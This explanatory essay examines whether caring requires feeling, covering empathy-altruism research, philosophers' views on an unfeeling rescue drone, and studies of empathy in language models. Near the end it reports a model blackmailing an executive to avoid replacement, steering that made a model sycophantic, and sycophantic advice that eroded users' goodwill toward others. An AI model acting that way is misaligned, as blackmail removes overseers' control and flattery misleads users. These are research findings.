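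These figures do not fit the multiplication in Maria's case very well. Other students had rated the importance of helping in the three situations at 3.3, 6.6 and 8.8 out of 10. The gap in concern between a relative and a near-stranger was 1.79, then 2.10, then 1.68, but it should have grown steadily if concern were need multiplied by value. The effects of need and closeness seem to have added rather than multiplied. The comparison is not decisive, because closeness is only a rough guide to value and ratings near the top of a seven-point scale have little room to rise. If the two effects do add, a great need might produce some concern even for a person we dislike.

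The results for helping are the main evidence for oneness. Students who felt more concern were willing to help more, even after the researchers controlled for sadness and personal distress. But once they also controlled for oneness, only oneness still predicted willingness to help. In their first experiment, with 90 students, oneness alone explained 30 per cent of the variation in willingness to help, compared with 0.36 per cent for concern alone. The same pattern appeared among near-strangers, so the difference between family and everyone else does not fully explain it.

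The measures may favour oneness. The students' options included letting the homeless person live with them rent-free, which people do for a sister but rarely for someone they recognize from a lecture, however sorry they feel. A question about whether two people are a "we" will predict such an offer because it measures how close they are. In the case of the two children, the students rated their oneness with the parent, who had died, but the help went to the children. A student might help because he sees something of himself in his friend's children, but he might also help simply because he values what his friend valued.

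Batson doubts that people really merge themselves with others, "except perhaps in some mystical states", and thinks that attachment may make us more aware of the other as a separate person. Someone who drives a homeless friend to look at flats, for example, still knows that the friend is the one without a home. Cialdini and colleagues accept this, saying that only conceptual identities merge, not bodies or circumstances. But if the driver knows that the friend is someone else and wants the friend to have a home, the final goal of the help is still another person's welfare. A sense of "we" might explain why the driver has that goal without making the goal about the driver.

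In 1997, Batson and five colleagues replied with their own experiments, in which students who felt more empathy helped more and measures of merging did not account for it. The Cialdini group objected in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* that these experiments had not ruled out all the reasonable nonaltruistic explanations together, and they offered new data and reanalyses in support of oneness. They argued that empathy by itself leads, at best, to superficial help.

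The word "superficial" is hard to reconcile with a result that Batson mentions in the comments under his essay. Mark Sibicky and colleagues gave volunteers a chance to help someone in a way that would benefit the person at first but might harm them later. Volunteers who felt concern gave less help than the others, which suggests that they were considering the person's long-term welfare. But someone who felt at one with the person might also give less help, so the result doesn't distinguish concern from oneness.

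The dispute is about the motive for helping and largely does not affect Batson's account of where concern comes from. Cialdini and colleagues agree with Batson that concern is a sign that one values another's welfare, but they disagree about why one values it. Batson (2009) does not claim that empathic concern motivates all help, or even all altruistic help. Neither side's results imply that people need a bond to feel concern, since the students reported some concern for people they would not say hello to on campus.

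### Choosing whether to empathize

People can also avoid feeling concern by not looking closely enough to see a need. Maibom raised this possibility in the comments under Batson's essay, writing that people often do not fully recognize someone's need when helping would be a burden. She referred to trainee priests in an experiment that Batson published with John Darley in 1973. The students were on their way to give a talk, and some thought they were late. They passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a hurry. Some who walked past said afterwards that they had not realized at the time that he might need help.

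In experiments published in 2019, Daryl Cameron, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues asked participants to choose repeatedly between two decks of cards showing photographs of people, often child refugees. For cards from one deck, participants had to describe the person's appearance. For cards from the other, the empathy deck, they had to try to feel what the person felt and then describe that feeling. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, they chose the empathy deck only about 35 per cent of the time.

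Participants reported that empathizing took more effort and that they felt less good at it. When the researchers told some of them that they were better at it than 95 per cent of other people, they stopped avoiding the empathy deck. Participants had no money to lose by empathizing, because nobody asked them for a donation. Sadness was not the whole explanation either, since they also avoided the deck when the faces were happy. In 2020 Amanda Ferguson, Cameron and Inzlicht found that people also chose empathy more often if they were paid for it.

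The volunteers who felt concern for strangers without being told to imagine anything had heard a person's story. Cameron's participants saw one anonymous face after another and had to put a feeling into words each time, which may be why the findings seem to conflict. It is easier to write "a boy of about eight in a blue coat" than to decide whether he looks frightened or only tired, so some of the effort people avoided may have been the effort of finding the words.

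In 2022, Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht asked people to feel compassion instead of sharing feelings, and people avoided that too, reporting that it took even more mental effort. In the last study, the researchers replaced the bare photographs with fuller and more vivid appeals for help. People still often preferred to avoid feeling compassion, but no more than they preferred to avoid responding objectively.

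Participants were less likely to avoid compassion for someone close to them than for someone distant, and they said compassion for the close person took less effort. A bond may therefore affect concern before any feeling begins, by making us more willing to pay attention.

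## Whether caring has to be felt

Most people who care about a stranger presumably also feel something for them. Some of the kidney donors may have been exceptions, if they gave on principle. But even they were capable of feeling concern, so their example can't show whether feeling is part of caring or only usually comes with it. An imaginary agent with no feelings is a clearer test.

Suppose an insurance company's drone is mapping damage over the flooded valley at night when it finds the farmer on a roof. From his movements and shouts it works out that he is cold, that he is looking for somebody, and that he is about to wade into water that would sweep him away. It stops the survey, lights up the top of a wall he can walk along, and stays above him until he reaches higher ground. By then its battery is too low for the flight home, so it comes down in the water and the company loses the night's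 map. Nobody is watching, the drone keeps no record, and it gets no reward. It has never met the farmer, and it feels nothing at any point. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any AI system has feelings, so the drone's lack of them is an assumption of the example.

We can't tell from the drone's behaviour why it helped. If the company pays out for every death, and the drone protects the farmer only to keep the payments down, it cares about him no more than the restaurant owner cares about his cook. So let us also assume that the farmer's welfare is one of the drone's final goals. Then it would have lit the wall even if he had been uninsured, and it would have tried to keep him on the roof if he had been safer there.

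### A goal or a reason

Batson defines altruistic motivation only by its final goal, not by any feeling, so the drone's motivation is altruistic. He does think that empathic concern produces this motivation in people, but that is a claim about its cause and not part of the definition.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that people can act for others without needing a feeling to move them. If a stranger were standing on your foot, you would not only dislike it but also think he had a reason to move. On Nagel's view, that reason comes from your pain, not from the stranger's feelings about you, and by the same argument other people's pain gives you reasons. Nagel thinks someone who denies this fails to see themselves as one person among others who are equally real. He accepts that a person who helps for such a reason wants to help, but says the desire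 can come from recognizing the reason.

On this view, the drone could be altruistic if it treats the farmer's danger as a reason to act. But it might have trouble following Nagel's argument, which starts from one's own case, because nobody can hurt the drone. It would have to start from something else, such as the fact that others can interfere with its goals. That seems a weaker starting point, since a thermostat also has something like a goal and nobody has a reason to respect that goal.

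Immanuel Kant distinguishes practical love from felt love in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Nobody can feel affection on command, he says, so the biblical command to love one's neighbour must concern practical love, which belongs to the will and consists in doing good from duty. His example is a kind man whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for others. The man still has the means to help people in need, and he drags himself out of his numbness to do so because it is right, though he feels no inclination to. Kant thinks the man's help has true moral worth only once he gives it from duty alone.

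In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that we should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons, because the sympathy we feel there can move us to act where the thought of duty might fail. But a being that reliably did its duty would not need sympathy to move it.

The drone's lack of feeling doesn't rule out practical love, but the drone may not be free enough for it. Kant thinks that a moral agent acts on principles it gives itself. He compares a being that is merely pushed along by its inner states to a roasting spit, which also turns by itself once somebody has wound it up. Engineers gave the drone its goal, and Kant would credit it with practical love only if it could adopt or reject that goal for reasons.

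### A commitment

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt also places care in the will, but does not base it on duty. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he calls love "a volitional matter" made up of desires, intentions and commitments. In a 1994 essay quoted in the online magazine The Philosophical Salon, he writes that the heart of love is "neither affective nor cognitive". According to *The Syndrome of Love* (2021), Frankfurt holds that love has less to do with feeling than with a practical, disinterested concern for the beloved's welfare.

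Frankfurt thinks that having a desire is not enough for caring. He imagines a loving father who suddenly has an urge to kill his son. The urge horrifies him, and he does everything he can to keep it from affecting his actions. The father has the desire, Frankfurt says, but does not really want his son dead. People make a desire their own by identifying with it, and he thinks they can care about things, instead of merely wanting them, because they can take a view of their own desires. An insect, by contrast, can cleverly adjust its flight to dodge a swatting hand without making a decision.

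So for Frankfurt, the drone's skill in protecting the farmer does not settle whether it cares. But suppose the drone can examine its own goals. It could delete the goal of protecting strangers and finish more surveys, but it keeps the goal because it is committed to protecting them. This comes close to what Frankfurt requires for caring, and none of it involves feeling. Frankfurt says that people usually identify with their desires without effort or noticing, so he can't demand much deliberation from the drone either. This weakens the objection that the drone's check is just another step in a program.

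He thinks that small children, like other animals, follow their strongest impulse. On his account, a two-year-old who brings her crying brother a blanket does not yet care about him. Most parents would disagree, and so does the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska.

### A pattern of feeling

In *Caring and Internality* (2007), Jaworska argues that caring about someone consists of many emotions and desires that centre on that person over time. We are glad when they do well, anxious when they are in danger and sad when they come to harm. Children can have this pattern long before they can examine their own desires, and Jaworska argues that some people with Alzheimer's disease still care after they have lost much of their ability to reflect.

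In *Freedom of the Heart*, Bennett Helm similarly gives emotions a central role in determining what a person values. The philosopher Elodie Malbois uses his idea of an emotion's "focus" to explain what it means to feel something for another person. The focus is whatever the person feeling the emotion cares about that makes the emotion intelligible, and it may differ from what the emotion is about. *What is Sympathy?* (Malbois, 2023) describes a man, Sirius, who fears that his ex-partner will get hurt while flying in a wingsuit. His fear is about the ex-partner, but its focus is his own weekend, because he needs someone to look after the children. A mother who worries that her plane might crash may be thinking of her own death, but the focus of her worry is her children.

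The focus affects what people do. Malbois imagines watching a small nephew ride his tricycle towards a table with a ceramic statue on it. Whether someone catches the boy or the statue depends on which one they fear for.

The drone does rather well on this test. It gave up its map to protect the farmer, moved its light when he moved, and stopped when he reached safety. But Helm regards emotions as ways of being pleased or pained by what happens to the things we care about, and the drone is neither pleased nor pained. Jaworska would also deny that it cares, because it has none of the emotions in the pattern she describes.

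Stephen Darwall, whom Malbois quotes, also defines sympathy as a feeling or emotion. It responds to a threat to someone's good, has that person as its object, and involves concern for them for their own sake. Darwall distinguishes wanting someone's welfare for its own sake from wanting it for that person's sake. Someone who wants the world to contain as much happiness as possible might want the farmer to be happy as part of that total, without caring about the farmer himself. If the drone has a goal of this sort, it lacks both the feeling and the concern for the farmer's own sake that Darwall's definition requires.

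According to *‘Care, Simpliciter’ and the Varieties of Empathetic Concern*, Darwall describes a form of empathy that is much like imagine-other perspective-taking and becomes sympathy only when concern is added.

| Account | Does the drone care about the farmer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Batson's definition of altruistic motivation | Its motivation is altruistic | The farmer's welfare is one of its final goals |
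| Nagel | It can act altruistically | It needs no feeling if it can recognize his need as a reason |
| Kant | It has practical love only if it acts on a principle of its own | Practical love belongs to the will |
| Frankfurt | Only if it is committed to its goal of protecting him | Caring depends on one's attitude to one's own desires |
| Jaworska | No | It has none of the emotions that make up caring |
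| Helm | No | Nothing that happens to the farmer pleases or pains it |
| Darwall | No | Sympathetic concern is a feeling |

None of these philosophers requires the drone to have met the farmer before. Jaworska's pattern takes time to appear, and Frankfurt says elsewhere that caring about something means being committed to continuing to want it. But that time comes after the drone and the farmer meet, so neither view requires a prior bond.

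### Numbness and loss

People can care without feeling anything at the time. A father still cares about his daughter while he is asleep, and a nurse at the end of a double shift may go on protecting her patients after she has stopped feeling anything for them. Kant's grieving man is a similar case. But all of these people, unlike the drone, are capable of feeling. The father, for example, would be frightened if someone woke him with bad news.

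It is hard to say why this capacity should matter. It may matter only as evidence of someone's goals. If a man feels nothing when his friend falls ill, we begin to suspect that he visits her for her money. We know the drone's goal because we assumed it, so we don't need its feelings as evidence.

Frankfurt's 1982 essay *The Importance of What We Care About* offers a better reason. He writes that a person who cares about something makes himself vulnerable to losses if it comes to harm. If the farmer drowned, the reader in Leeds would lose something, even though she has never met him. The drone would fail to reach one of its goals and go back to its survey. One could call the failure a loss, but it is doubtful that it would be a loss *to* the drone if the drone can't experience anything.

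Ordinary talk of caring combines a stable commitment to someone's good, for that person's sake, with a personal stake in how things go for them. The drone could have the commitment without feeling, but probably not the stake. The farmer on the roof needs the commitment. However, someone who heard only that the drone "cared" about him would naturally but wrongly assume that it would mind losing him.

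### What patients and friends want from empathy

Many of the objections to machine empathy come from people who study medicine and psychotherapy. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that AI cannot provide the empathy that patients need, however good the technology becomes. It cites evidence that empathy improves treatment in three ways. Patients hint at a worry, for example by saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and explain more only if the doctor responds to the worry. They follow about half of the medical advice they receive, and are more likely to follow it if they trust the doctor, which depends partly on whether the doctor seems worried too. People with cancer cope better with the diagnosis if they sense empathy when they hear it.

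Montemayor and colleagues argue that AI lacks the motivation to help, which directs a carer's attention to what matters for a particular patient. Without it, they think, a machine's helpful answers would be right only by accident. They say explicitly that their argument is not that machines have no conscious experience. In their view, the person who gives empathy need not have any particular inner sensation, and even a conscious computer would fall short.

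This argument requires much the same thing as Batson's definition, and we have assumed that the drone has it. The drone didn't help by accident, because it would have acted differently if the farmer had needed something else. Montemayor and colleagues would presumably reply that no such drone is possible. They say that AI systems lack the necessary autonomy and motivation, but they give little reason why this must be true of every possible system. They also describe empathy as biological and emotional, which would exclude the drone more firmly but is hard to reconcile with their claim that the argument doesn't rest on conscious experience. *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, by Currie, makes a narrower claim that may be easier to defend, that GPT has no interests or values of its own. If that is right, GPT lacks more than feeling, but the claim covers only one family of systems.

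The psychologist Anat Perry, who wrote *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), objects for a different reason. She accepts that AI can assess emotions and talk about them usefully, according to *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), a report of her talk in the student newspaper The Justice. But "empathy is hard work", she said, and people value it partly because the other person is spending limited time and effort on them. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes a reason for this. When someone empathizes with us, we learn something about how close we are and whether they will be there in future. We learn less if empathizing takes them no time or effort.

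A friend who stays on the phone until two in the morning shows that you matter to her, because she has to work the next day. If she could hold a thousand such conversations at once without getting tired, you would learn much less about how much you matter to her from the one she has with you. The drone also gave something up, so sacrifice alone doesn't distinguish it from the friend. But it would have given up the same for anyone on that roof, so the farmer can't conclude that it will visit him next week.

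Perry's objection is therefore partly about bonds. A person may be able to feel concern for a stranger without a bond, but the stranger may hope the concern is a sign of one, or the start of one. An unfeeling agent could disappoint this hope and still be committed to the stranger's welfare, as could a kind paramedic who never thinks of the patient again.

### The comparison with psychopathy

Montemayor and colleagues also ask whether a machine that understood emotions without feeling any would be "psychopathic". People with psychopathy can often tell what others feel but care little about it. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar pattern in large language models, which did better than people on tests of understanding emotions but worse on tests of sharing them.

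Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, makes a much stronger version of this argument. Psychopaths are dangerous, he writes, because they can imitate empathy, win people's trust and then exploit them without regret. He thinks an AI system's empathy would be the same kind of imitation. In his view, we know that murder is wrong because we know what suffering is like, and this knowledge requires a central nervous system, which engineers could not manufacture. He concludes that even a conscious AI system could not have reliable ethics, because its rules would have no basis in experience and it could drop them "within a processing cycle".

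The trouble with the comparison is that a psychopath typically feels little for other people and also places little value on their welfare. He also wants things for himself, such as money or status, and exploits people to get them. To find out which of these traits makes him dangerous, we have to look at cases in which only some of them are present.

A person may feel another's pain without valuing that person's welfare. A sadist, for example, may share some of his victim's pain and enjoy it, and sharing it does not make him less dangerous. A person may also value another's welfare while feeling nothing, as Kant's grieving man does, and people in need have no reason to fear him. These cases suggest that the psychopath's main fault is that he does not value other people. If so, the drone is not much like a psychopath, since it values the farmer's welfare and has no selfish purpose that his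 death would serve.

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) adds that a psychopath's emotional system responds weakly, whereas a language model has no such system, so findings about psychopathy do not show what a language model is doing.

Stewart could reply that people come to value each other through feeling. This has some support, since Batson's volunteers valued a person more after feeling empathy for them. Perhaps people with psychopathy value others so little because they have felt so little for them since childhood. A machine without feelings could not learn to value people this way, so its designers would have to find another way and check that it had worked. A machine that only appeared to value people could be as dangerous as Stewart fears. But the danger would come from its failure to value people, and its lack of feeling would be one reason those values were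 hard to instil.

Stewart also worries about sudden change, and a machine whose values could change overnight would be a poor guardian. But human concern is not very stable either, as the hurried trainee priests showed, and Stewart himself accepts that people under stress put their own interests first. A good guardian needs to hold its values firmly. Feeling may make human values firmer, but we would need evidence to conclude that nothing else could do the same for a machine.

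Some researchers would rather give machines feelings. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on understanding and performance, which encourages "sociopathic behaviors". They recommend machines that are artificially vulnerable and fully empathic.

Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, describe how engineers might begin. A low battery could be a robot's version of hunger, and an overheated motor its version of being too hot. A central unit, modelled on the insula, could mark such states as bad. Human carers would then praise and comfort the robot as parents do a baby, and it could learn from them to connect its own states with other people's expressions. Lim built a simple robot along these lines. But Lim and Yalçin point out that a robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger when its battery runs down, and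 few people think it feels bad when that happens.

Lim and Yalçin doubt that anyone should build a robot that could really suffer. It would be a new victim, and it would have a motive to remove whatever caused its pain, possibly including the people who came to it for comfort. This is a strong objection to the proposed cure for psychopathic machines. The drone gave up its way home without hesitation because it had nothing to fear. A vulnerable drone might have shared some of the farmer's terror, but it would also have been afraid for itself and, like a bystander in personal distress, might have left.

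### Real help and simulated feeling

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, such as what causes it and how it affects behaviour, and not by what it is made of. A functionalist about caring could say that the drone cares about the farmer because his needs guide its attention, plans and choices in the right way. Some functionalists would also reject the example's assumption that the drone feels nothing. If feelings are also defined by what they do, a drone that did everything a worried rescuer does, inwardly as well as outwardly, would be worried.

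Against this, Stewart quotes a thought experiment by Jordan Wales. In principle, someone could work through every step of a simulated brain with a pencil and a notebook. Wales thinks the notebook would not be conscious, just as a physics student's homework has no gravity and a flight simulator doesn't fly. A functionalist can answer that some simulations are the real thing. A simulated calculation is a calculation, and a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess. Nobody has settled whether simulated feeling would also be real feeling.

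The drone's help does not depend on the answer. Whatever went on inside it, the farmer is standing on dry ground.

A more practical version of functionalism appears in health research. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health professionals usually define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. On that definition, it would be unfair to say that AI can't be empathic because it can't feel, since nobody holds doctors to that standard. The point about consistency is fair, but the definition leaves out caring as well as feeling. The land dealer who wanted the farmer's fields could meet it by writing him a sympathetic letter. *Why care resists coding* sets a much richer standard, treating care as an embodied and emotional practice between people who are vulnerable to each other. It mainly objects to AI that replaces human carers,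 and is more accepting of AI that helps clinicians who remain answerable to their patients. Its standard rules out an unfeeling carer, but also a kidney donor who never meets the recipient.

The psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz (*In praise of empathic AI*, 2024) ask what expressions of empathy do for the people who receive them, leaving aside whether AI can be empathic. They argue that a person who feels heard may benefit even if the words come from a machine, much as people become attached to characters in a television series. A machine doesn't get tired, and in their informal tests ChatGPT did not favour one group of people over another. They also warn that people might lose patience with the limited empathy of friends, leave comforting others to machines, or receive sympathy for plans that somebody ought to talk them out of.

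These benefits would not show that the machine cares. A novel can comfort a lonely reader without caring about her. The drone might also have protected the farmer without comforting him, if its glaring light and noise had frightened him.

### Whether an expression of care is honest

An agent can care and still express it dishonestly. Suppose the drone truthfully tells the farmer over a loudspeaker, "I'll keep the light on you until you're across." If it then adds, "I was so frightened for you", it is saying something false, even though it has just dropped everything else it was doing to help him. Conversely, a telephone helpline's computer that cares about nobody can say honestly, "This is an automated service, and I can give you the address of a shelter."

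*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* criticizes present AI systems on the ground that a claim to share someone's feeling is untruthful if the system shares nothing, however well it words its reply. This criticism assumes that the system has no feelings, and it also depends on what the listener takes the words to mean. When a bank clerk says "I'm sorry for your loss", few customers conclude that the clerk is grieving. The same words from a machine that presents itself as a close friend could mislead badly. D'Cruz points out in an online comment that writing does not make an expression of empathy less genuine, since nobody thinks less of the letters of Eloise and Abelard because they wrote them down. The letters would mislead only if the writer lacked the feelings they described.

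Both sides object to misleading people about a machine's empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues call it dishonest and manipulative to use empathic AI without telling people. Montemayor and colleagues give the example of someone with dementia who feels less lonely because they believe a machine's affection is real. The comfort may be genuine, but they think the deception shows too little respect for the person, and would prefer supervised visits from a real animal.

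They disagree about what disclosure achieves. Montemayor and colleagues argue that calling the service "empathy" is misleading even if everyone knows that a machine provides it, because hospitals short of money may come to offer it in place of a nurse's time. They suggest calling it "AI feedback on emotions" instead. That name suits a program that helps people reflect on their moods, but it would not suit the drone, which gave the farmer no feedback.

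A developer who doesn't know whether a system has feelings could have it say that the question is unsettled and promise only what it can reliably do. Having it deny feelings wouldn't make it honest, because "I feel nothing" may be as unfounded as "I feel your pain".

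## What is known about perspective-taking and concern in AI systems

We assumed that the drone valued the farmer's welfare. Researchers who study real AI systems cannot assume this, so they look at what a system writes, what it does, and what happens inside it as it runs. Most of this work is on large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train them to act as assistants.

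### Tests of understanding

Language models do better than the average person on written tests of emotional understanding. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five standard tests, in which the test-taker reads about a situation and picks the emotion someone would feel or the best way to handle it. The models averaged 81 per cent correct, compared with 56 per cent for people in earlier research.

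The low scores for sharing feelings in *Heartificial Intelligence* come from a different kind of test, the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire. Respondents report on themselves, for example on how often it upsets them to see someone treated disrespectfully. *Heartificial Intelligence* takes the low scores as a sign that models lack real emotional experience. But developers train models in how to write about themselves, and they could raise the score by training a model to give warmer answers. Neither a high nor a low score therefore shows much about what a model feels.

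Models also do well when a test asks what somebody believes. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 equalled or beat people on several tests of this kind. Yuling Gu and colleagues then tested whether models use such inferences to predict what people will do. In one story, a woman takes a tin of mouldy crisps to the supermarket till. Models usually answered correctly that she did not know about the mould, but were much worse at predicting that she would therefore pay for the tin. Models that reason step by step before answering did better, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the weakness may have shrunk.

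Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a model notices feelings without being prompted, because a question like "What does Anna feel?" tells it to look for one. In ordinary use, a man might ask only for help rewording an invitation, and mention in passing that his wife's name has to come off it. A model that answered every test question correctly could still correct his grammar and miss his grief. Even if it noticed his grief, this would not show that it cared, just as understanding the farmer's letter did not show that the land dealer cared.

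### How people rate the replies

Many people find AI replies more empathic than human ones. In four experiments in 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova, Inzlicht and a colleague asked 556 people to compare AI and human replies to descriptions of good and bad personal experiences. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders. They still preferred the AI replies when they knew which ones an AI had written.

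Matan Rubin and colleagues, including Perry, seemed to find the opposite in the same year. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, they gave people replies to their own emotional experiences and said the replies came from a person or an AI. People found a reply more empathic and supportive if they thought a person had written it, especially when it emphasized shared feeling and care. Many were willing to wait much longer for a reply from a person instead of getting one immediately from an AI.

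These results are compatible because Ovsyannikova compared different texts, while Rubin compared the effects of different labels. An AI reply could be better written and still lose some of its appeal when the reader learns that an AI wrote it.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied both who wrote a text and who readers believed had written it. They used advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, choosing the 50 texts by people and the 50 by GPT-4 that earlier readers had found most human. Some participants believed that everything they read came from people, and others that it all came from an AI. They rated, from 1 to 5, how far the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state, to have similar emotions or experiences, and to be motivated to engage empathetically. The table gives average ratings from the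 first experiment, which had 641 participants, some of whom saw no label.

| The author seemed to | AI text, "human" label | AI text, "AI" label | Human text, "human" label | Human text, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the friend's emotions | 4.18 | 3.98 | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| Have similar emotions or experiences | 3.34 | 3.23 | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| Be motivated to engage empathetically | 4.32 | 4.13 | 3.96 | 3.86 |

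Readers gave the AI texts higher ratings for detecting emotions and for motivation, whichever label they carried. The labels made no reliable difference, but nearly a third of the original participants could not remember which label they had seen. Festor and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 500 participants, repeating the label on every page. Readers who believed an AI had written the advice rated it lower for shared emotion (3.08 compared with 3.41) and for overall quality. The drop in perceived motivation fell just short of the researchers' strict threshold for significance. These results are closer to Rubin's, but the participants were judging advice meant for someone else. A person about to lose a partner might care more about who is writing.

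All of these studies measure the reader's impression. A participant who agrees that the author "seems to be motivated" is judging a text, and the land dealer's sympathetic letter might also get a 5. The ratings don't show whether the system would help the friend if doing so set back its other goals.

Some users themselves distinguish perspective-taking from concern. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had at some point found a chatbot empathic. Most of them thought that human empathy must include caring and emotional resonance, and that AI empathy had neither. They nevertheless told chatbots very private things, because the replies were helpful and showed a detailed understanding of their situation.

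### Emotion concepts inside a language model

A more direct approach is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, its activity at each word is a long list of numbers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the matching stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's activity for each emotion, such as "sad" or "loving". They could then measure how strongly each direction was active when the model processed other texts.

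In one test, a user wrote cheerfully that they had taken some Tylenol, their pain was gone, and they wanted help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the model's "terrified" direction became more active, although the user felt great in both versions. Like people's pity for Hume's captive prince, this activity followed the danger rather than the person's feelings.

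The model also represented the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, using two nearly unrelated sets of directions. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no special set for the assistant. The same directions served for the user, the assistant and two invented people talking to each other. A mother who shares her son's pain uses her own capacity for pain, whereas the model seems to have learned about emotions from characters in general and then applied this to the assistant as one more character.

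These directions influence what the model does. The researchers could artificially strengthen or weaken them, which they call steering. In one test, an earlier version of the model played a company's email assistant. The emails showed that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" direction raised this to 72 per cent, and strengthening the "calm" direction lowered it to zero. An emotion concept can therefore change how a model treats a person, whether or not the model feels anything.

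The "loving" direction seems closest to concern. In eight test conversations, it became more active just before the model replied, even when the user had complained that its last answer was useless. But strengthening it made the model more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users when it should not have. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model without steering politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to check. With "loving" strengthened, it told the user the paintings were a profound gift. By contrast, Sibicky's volunteers who felt concern gave less help when that help might do harm later. The "loving" direction may capture a warm manner more than any interest in the user's long-term good.

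Training can partly separate a model's internal representation of love from the concern it expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a model before and after it was trained as an assistant, using a message from someone who had given up most friends and family in favour of the chatbot. The "loving" direction was highly active in both versions. The earlier version began by saying it was honoured by the user's trust, while the later one began with worry about the user's isolation. The later reply is what one would hope for from a friend, but it could come from a rule about lonely users as easily as from valuing this particular user.

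Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the results with what emotions do in animals. Fear changes what an animal attends to, how fast it decides and what it wants, while the directions in Claude change its output without reorganizing the model in this way. Most of these directions also track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting state. An attachment or grief lasting months would need something more durable, although a model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation.

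Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked for empathy itself, which he defined as willingness to sacrifice efficiency at a task to meet a person's needs. This is close to what the drone did when it abandoned its survey. In three small models he found a direction that distinguished empathic from unempathic text almost perfectly. One model had no safety training, so the direction does not depend on that training. Steering was less reliable, working in 65 per cent of cases in one model and 62 per cent in another. In the model without safety training, steering towards empathy worked 94 per cent of the time, but steering away from it made the output break down into blanks and scraps of code.

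*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) also reports that steering along such directions only partly shifts automated empathy scores. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to steer three parts of a supportive reply separately: expressing warmth, showing understanding and asking questions. However, changing one tended to change the others. These results concern what models write. A model trained on thousands of novels can presumably tell a generous act from a selfish one, but this ability does not make it generous.

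### People and animals outside the conversation

How a system treats someone who is not there is a better test of concern than how it treats its users, who can reward kindness by coming back or giving it a good rating. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book trips for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. For a customer who wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville, for example, a model could book a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five harmless options, such as a flamenco show.

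An agent that booked at random would have avoided harming animals 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so 19 per cent of the time. These figures look worse than they are, because Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made the harmful option the best fit for the customer's request. A model that ignored animal welfare and chose whatever best matched the request would score well below chance. To separate the effect of disregarding animals from that of following requests, one could add requests that a harmless option fits best and measure how often the models still choose the best match.

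The models' scores rose by 48 percentage points on average when Brazilek and colleagues told them they worked for a company that favoured trips good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94 per cent. The models could evidently identify trips that harm animals but, like the offenders with psychopathy in Meffert's study, mostly needed prompting. However, they may only have been following the company's stated preference, as an assistant with no feeling for animals would.

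The models' choices also varied widely between similar cases. Without the company's values, they avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. Across the 13 scenarios, models were more likely to avoid an activity if its effects on animals had received more public attention. An agent that valued the animals themselves would have less reason to treat the two activities differently, though people's concern also depends on news coverage.

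*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared the advice that sycophantic and less sycophantic models gave people about quarrels. The sycophantic models were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, and people who used them became less willing to repair the conflict. These people also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its model to please customers may therefore also train it to neglect other people.

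*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of whether personal relationships change a model's answers. Six models were given 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models predicted that people would often protect those close to them. When asked whether it is right to report the crime, the models nearly always said yes, and their answers to "Do you report it?" were closer to this standard than to their predictions about people. A closer relationship still made them somewhat less likely to say they would report the crime. However, the test varied only the witness's relationship to the culprit, not to the victim, and the models had no actual relationship with the culprit.

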